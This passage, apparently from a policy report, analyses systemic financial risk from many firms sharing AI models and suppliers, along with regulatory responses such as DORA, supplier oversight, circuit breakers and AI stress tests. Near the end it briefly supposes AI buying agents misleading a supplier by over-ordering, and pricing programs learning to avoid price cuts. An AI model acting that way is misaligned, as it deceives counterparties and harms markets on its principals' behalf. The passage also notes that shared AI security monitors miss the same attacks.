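| 100 | 5% | 1.15 |

Above 100 agents the last figure stops rising, because all of the worst 5% of cases are already attacks.

These results depend on the attacker's gain growing with the number of users while the cost of an attack stays the same. But a supplier with more customers can afford better security, so a widely used model, though a more valuable target, isn't necessarily an easier one. If each new customer in the example above paid for defences that raised the cost of an attack by 1, the shared model would never become the better target. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are again only illustrative.

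They also warn against judging the danger by past attacks. Criminals who want money mostly choose small, poorly defended victims, so most recorded attacks are of this kind. An attacker who wants to bring down a shared supplier may not appear in the statistics until he succeeds. If such an attack had a 4% chance of happening each year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of a decade without one. We would also expect a decade without one if the danger were tiny, so this argument shows that the record is a poor guide, not that a large attack is likely.

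### How the three risks combine

Suppose someone feeds false prices into a data service that many funds' trading agents rely on. The agents sell at once, their sales lower the real price, and other funds sell in response. Without the attacker, the sell-off wouldn't happen that day. If each fund used a different data service, only one fund would lose money. If the other funds' agents didn't react to the falling price, the damage would end with the first round of sales. A regulator who can't catch the attacker can still limit the harm by reducing either the funds' reliance on one data service or their agents' selling in response to falling prices.

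AI also shortens the time firms have to repair a weakness. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that financial firms may lose some of the time they rely on to install fixes while keeping services running. It predicts that AI will uncover more critical weaknesses, including in widely used open-source components and at shared suppliers. Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a fix, and attackers used to need 40 days to exploit a newly published weakness. If AI cuts those 40 days to 5, the bank is exposed for 25 days, and so is every other bank with the same component and procedures.

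Defenders can use AI too, and a shared supplier can sometimes repair all its customers' systems at once. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that firms may also run their security monitoring on the same foundation model. In that case, adding more copies of the monitor does little to catch attacks the model tends to miss. A break-in that gets past one bank's monitor would probably get past the other banks' monitors too.

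### How officials and experts rank the risks

Financial authorities gave AI-assisted cyber-attacks much more prominence in 2026. The Bank of England wrote in its July stability report that rapid advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks to the financial system. It listed this alongside high asset prices, government debt and private credit, without ranking the four. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, describe two dangers from the Bank's report: investors' heavy bets on AI and banks' greater vulnerability to attack. Only the attacks are misuse, since the bets are ordinary investment decisions.

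In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Bank of England, governor Andrew Bailey pointed to evidence that recent models had made a sudden advance in cyber capability. These models can carry out longer and more complex software tasks and recover from their own errors, which also helps them find and exploit weaknesses. According to UK Finance (2026), a trade body for banks, the July report's message was that cyber risk is not new, but AI could change its speed, scale and economics.

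Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He expressed similar concerns in an FSB letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, so the letter and the Bank's report are not fully independent judgements. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that the focus on AI was a departure from his previous two letters.

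The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* and a Reuters story by Seers both reported that Bailey considered cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for the global financial system. In the press release from the FSB (2026), however, the phrase appears in a passage about advanced AI, after separate warnings about government debt, private credit and share prices. It may mean only that cyber risk is the most immediate of AI's dangers. "Immediate" also refers to timing, so a slower risk could still do more harm.

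Much of Bailey's concern about attacks is also a concern about firms' ordinary commercial choice of suppliers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he wrote that AI-assisted attacks could undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because a few outside suppliers serve so many firms. An attack on one bank's own software would worry him less. The Record reports that he asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or a technology they share, at once.

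The Bank and the FSB are responsible for financial stability, so neither compared a bank failure with an engineered disease or a gradual loss of human control. Surveys of AI experts cover a wider range of harms. In late 2023 Katja Grace and co-authors asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The share that answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Concern about inequality, which is a result of ordinary commercial use, was thus almost as common as concern about a severe form of misuse. But none of the scenarios was a financial crash or the failure of a model that many firms share, and the survey predates most commercial use of AI agents.

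Risto Uuk and co-authors surveyed 76 experts in 2024 about systemic risks from general-purpose AI, including risks to critical infrastructure. They asked the experts which of 27 safeguards would be effective and technically feasible, not which risk was most serious. The answers can't be used to rank the risks, because an expert might strongly favour audits against a danger she considers small, or see no good safeguard against the one she fears most.

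## What could regulators and firms do about it?

Many of the safeguards that experts favour, such as audits, examine one firm or one AI system at a time, so they can miss a weakness that many firms share. Suppose a supervisor allows lenders to wrongly reject up to 10% of sound applicants. She sends the same 10,000 fictional applicants, all of them sound, to three lenders. Each rejects 1,000, so all three pass. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, about 10 applicants get no loan from anyone, but if they share a model, the same 1,000 applicants are rejected by all three. Each lender rejects 1,000 either way, so the supervisor can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the lists of names.

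Macroprudential policy is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system rather than of single firms. Cecchetti and colleagues note that laws that protect individuals, such as the EU's AI Act, may also help the whole system indirectly by keeping AI out of some of the riskiest tasks.

### Oversight of shared suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage and test their technology, report serious failures and deal with suppliers. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical. They consider how much the financial system depends on the supplier, whether it supports essential activities and whether customers have alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A supplier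 with modest sales can therefore qualify if many banks need it to make payments.

In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One supervisor leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the lead supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It can't fine a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of the service, but the firms would then lose a service the law is meant to keep available to them.

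Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control European regulators have over American cloud companies in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. DORA's third-party list includes some of these companies' EU subsidiaries, but a fault can start elsewhere, as in October 2025, when an Amazon outage that began in Virginia affected a British bank. Under DORA, regulators can carry out inspections outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the other country's authority doesn't object.

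Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates these suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle first, in July 2026. It added five more on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, and the government expects the list to stay short.

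One of those services is probably Aladdin, BlackRock's investment management software, which many institutions use. The British regime is about resilience, so the regulators will want to know whether Aladdin would keep running after a cyber-attack. They could be satisfied that it would, even if the software led all its users to underestimate the same risk.

By early December 2026 neither list included a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable (CNA, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Regulators already oversee part of the AI supply chain, because Google and Microsoft sell AI through their cloud businesses.

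For now, European regulators reach the specialist developers mainly through their customers. In July 2026, the EU supervisors told financial firms to strengthen their defences against risks from the most advanced models, but placed no new duties on the developers (Mondaq, *Frontier AI And DORA*, 2026). DORA already requires firms to include certain rights in their contracts with suppliers, such as the right to audit the supplier and to leave. A large bank can insist on these rights, but a small lender whose chatbot vendor rents a model from a developer has no contract with that developer.

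There is little evidence so far on whether oversight works. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Failures at suppliers caused about 29% of them, or roughly 980, and cyber-attacks about 10%. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. These are the first figures of their kind, so nobody can compare them with the years before DORA. They also count firms' reports rather than separate causes, so one event can appear many times, as the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025 did. CNA mentions a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 that affected European firms for hours and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. Both companies were on the list, but two outages aren't enough to show whether being listed prevented others.

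### Which models do firms share?

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors used these registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers. Supervisors could extend the registers to record which foundation model each product uses and what the product decides. Suppose 60 of 100 lenders use model A to write advertisements, while the ten largest, which make half of all loans, use model B to approve them. Ranking the models by number of customers would put model A first, although a fault in model B would do far more damage.

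Knowing the names of the models lenders use isn't enough either. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. A supervisor would learn more by sending every lender the same fictional applicants, as in the example above, and repeating the test after major updates.

Once supervisors know which firms share a model, they could charge those firms for sharing it. In the earlier example of ten firms, each saves €500 a year by using the shared model instead of its own. A yearly charge of slightly more than €500 would remove that advantage. Supervisors wouldn't need all ten firms to stop sharing. When seven have their own models, society's expected extra loss is below €500 a year, so it isn't worth spending €500 to move an eighth firm.

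Such a charge could do harm if the firms' own models are much less reliable than the shared one. Suppose they fail in 10% of years instead of 1.5%. If all ten firms leave the shared model, together they lose an extra €90,000 a year. Society's expected loss is still about €16,000 a year, because five or more of the separate models will sometimes fail in the same year by chance. The total of €106,000 is more than the €100,000 that sharing the model costs society. But real firms may be able to get some variety without losing much accuracy. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different developer. A supervisor would still have to understand ten models instead of one.

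A firm can also prepare to work without its model. The lender with four loan officers can judge only 40 of its 400 daily applications by hand. If its supervisor made it switch the model off for a day and show that it could handle the 100 urgent applications, it would need ten officers. Several lenders could save money by sharing a reserve of officers, but the reserve would be too small if they all needed it on the same day.

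Some firms already have a technical backup. The payments company Form3 says it runs its services on several clouds at once, so that payments continue if one fails (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, 2026). This is easier with ordinary software, which does the same thing on every cloud, than with AI models. A backup model may approve different borrowers from the main one, so a lender has to test the backup's decisions as well as its connection.

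### Slowing a chain reaction

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves by more than a set amount. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a study of European markets as evidence that halts reduce price swings. They expect that as AI spreads, authorities will need circuit breakers that cover more of the market and halt trading more often, and will probably need AI to help run them.

A trading halt works best if the reason for selling can disappear while trading is stopped. In the earlier example where all the funds hold the same bonds, the price has fallen by about 5% after the first round of forced sales. If trading stopped there, the funds' lenders could relax their limits, and pension funds would have time to look for bargains. If neither happened, the funds would have to sell just as much when trading resumed.

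Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the halt. Cecchetti and colleagues mention research in which price swings grew sharply as the price approached the limit. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall in a leading index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abandoned it.

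Firms can limit their own software too, for example by capping what an agent may trade or transfer in an hour. American and European rules already require controls on automated trading, but firms' controls don't always work. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Regulators later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Even a cap that works mainly protects the firm that sets it. If 1,000 funds each keep to a limit of €10 million an hour, together they can still sell €10 billion of the same bonds in that hour.

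Regulators may, by contrast, want firms to install security fixes faster. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing them, because AI helps people find weaknesses sooner, CNA reports. But more frequent updates increase the chance of disruption, a risk that the Bank of England raised in its July stability report, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI is making the financial system more vulnerable*. After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing that type of update in stages. If the first stage covers 5% of customers and the company notices a fault before the next stage, the fault crashes only about a twentieth as many machines as it would in a full release, but the other 95% of customers wait longer for protection.

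### The ESRB committee's proposals

In a December 2025 report for the ESRB's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues mostly propose adjusting existing financial rules. Banks might need more capital if AI makes cyber-attacks more frequent, and more cash or easily sold assets if depositors can withdraw their money faster. Supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly. Central banks might have to lend more quickly and to more kinds of institution.

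Extra capital could prevent the credit shortage in the earlier lending example, where a bad year cut a lender's capital from 8 to 6, too little to support its remaining loans of 98. If the regulator had required the lender to hold 10 in good years and let it use the extra 2 in a bad one, it would still have 8 after the loss, enough to support all 98. If capital costs the lender 6 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, holding the extra 2 costs 0.12 a year for every 100 it lends.

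Capital buffers absorb losses whatever their cause, so a supervisor doesn't have to guess which model will fail. But capital won't restart payments after an outage. The Bank of England released one such buffer in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and banks kept lending, though government guarantees also encouraged them to. In July 2026 it proposed to let banks reduce some of their buffers more easily in a crisis, according to Eastern Eye.

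Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools are probably sufficient once regulators have adjusted them, but they write that dependence on a few AI providers, similar models and more frequent cyber-attacks may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". These exceptions include the main ways AI could make many firms fail at once, so their general confidence in existing tools is less reassuring than it sounds.

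They also propose labels that show customers when and how a financial product uses AI. A saver could then avoid funds that leave decisions to a model. But if two funds have the same label, she can't tell whether they use the same model and are likely to lose money together.

Another proposal is to make AI providers bear some of the losses from their products, for much the same reason that mortgage lenders want borrowers to put in some of their own money. Firms would also have to show that they understand the risks before they use AI. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the law would first have to settle who is responsible when AI causes harm. Making providers bear a large share of the losses could also drive out small developers and leave customers more dependent on the big ones.

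All of these measures need supervisors who can follow the technology. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that European authorities pool their staff and computing, since each has a tight budget and competes with banks and technology companies for experts. Ideally, they would also build their own AI systems, because a supervisor that used the same foundation model as the banks might miss the same errors.

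### What would an AI stress test contain?

A stress test examines how firms would cope with a specified bad event. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the FCA to publish guidance for firms by the end of the year. Since then the Treasury has designated nine critical suppliers, and the Bank has used simulations to study how AI agents might herd. The committee had asked for tests of whether particular firms could cope with an AI failure, and neither step provides them.

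Such a test could use any of these scenarios.

| | A supplier stops | A shared model is wrong | Agents all sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | A foundation model is down for three days | Defaults by the self-employed rise from 2% to 12% | A false report says a large bank has failed |
| Firms | The largest small-business lenders | The same lenders and the funds that finance them | Hedge funds, their lenders and an exchange |
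| Shared suppliers | The model's developer, its cloud provider and the backups | The model's developer and the source of its training records | The news service and the agents' foundation model |
| Measure of failure | Lenders decide under 70% of applications within two days | Lending to sound businesses falls by a fifth | Bond prices fall by 10% or trading stops |

The measures of failure cover disruption to the service as well as whether each firm survives. A lender can easily survive three days without its model, but its customers may not get the credit they need.

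The firms also have to take the test together, because a firm testing its plan alone would not discover that its backup can't serve all the firms relying on it. Suppose 20 lenders each receive 5,000 applications a day. Twelve plan to switch to the same backup model and report that they could handle all their applications. The other eight would rely on their staff, who can handle a tenth of theirs. If the backup's developer can handle only 20,000 more applications a day, the 20 lenders together could decide only 24,000 of their 100,000 daily applications.

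In an exercise with about 50 financial firms that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England found that some investment funds had counted on borrowing more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. The exercise was about a shock to financial markets, not AI.

A stress test covers only the events its designers imagine. Some lenders may not know which foundation model their vendor uses. Publishing detailed results could also show an attacker which supplier to target. The Bank could publish the overall result and give the details only to the firms and suppliers involved.

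### Does autonomous AI need its own rules?

Under existing law, a lender that treats applicants unlawfully is responsible whether a person or a model made the decision. Such law applies now, covers systems that nobody has invented yet, and avoids disputes about what counts as AI. Special rules for today's agents may be out of date within a year or two. Cecchetti and colleagues also advise authorities not to overreact.

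*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation holds firms responsible on the assumption that they can foresee and control what their systems do. Firms are less able to do either when an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal. The lender may also miss a danger because a supplier keeps it confidential or doesn't know about it, or because it appears only when several suppliers' products work together. The paper would keep the lender primarily responsible but also give duties to the developers and vendors who shape the risk. Microsoft helped fund the research.

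Some British officials have similar concerns. A 2026 FCA review, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that the regulator may not always be able to find somebody responsible for what AI decides. Eastern Eye reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has suggested that increasingly autonomous AI may eventually need dedicated regulation because existing rules assume more human involvement.

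Rules about responsibility would not solve the problem of shared failures. Every lender could have a manager who understands its agent and answers for its mistakes, but none of these managers would know that other lenders' agents make the same mistakes. Somebody has to compare the agents' mistakes across firms, whatever legislators decide about autonomy.

National rules also have limited reach. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Where duties applied, they mostly fell on the firms that use AI.

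Strict rules could push some activity abroad. A hedge fund can move its trading to another country fairly easily, but lending is harder to move because borrowers such as plumbers need a lender that operates in their own country. AI developers may not have to move at all. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide full safety documents only in Europe. But if European rules make a developer change the model itself, customers elsewhere may benefit too. Supervisors can also share what they learn. Business Quarter reports that EU and British supervisors signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on critical suppliers.

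### Risks that fall outside these rules

Supplier oversight under DORA and the British regime protects financial services, so a fault in software shared by hospitals or food distributors would concern these regulators only if it also threatened finance. Competition law does little about pricing programs that each learn on their own to avoid cutting prices. It also makes no one responsible for stopping two factories' AI buying agents from misleading their supplier by ordering more than the factories need.

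These rules do even less to address the slow loss of human influence. Cecchetti and colleagues leave the more disruptive economic scenarios out of their assessment because those scenarios are so uncertain. The AI Act requires human oversight of each system that scores loan applicants, but a lender could comply by keeping one trained person in charge of each model, even as its models took over nearly all the decisions that its staff and directors used to make.

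Fallback tests, in which a lender works without its model once a quarter, would help a little because the lender would need to keep people who know how to lend. If regulators required the tests for every lender in the country, none would lose customers to a domestic rival that skipped them. The tests would preserve loan officers' skills, but not necessarily directors' understanding of why the company lends to some industries and not others.

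An extended register of models could also record the share of lending decisions that no person reviews, which is close to an indicator that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. A regulator would then have to decide how high that share may go. It would probably face opposition from borrowers as well as lenders, since a limit could make loans slower and more expensive.
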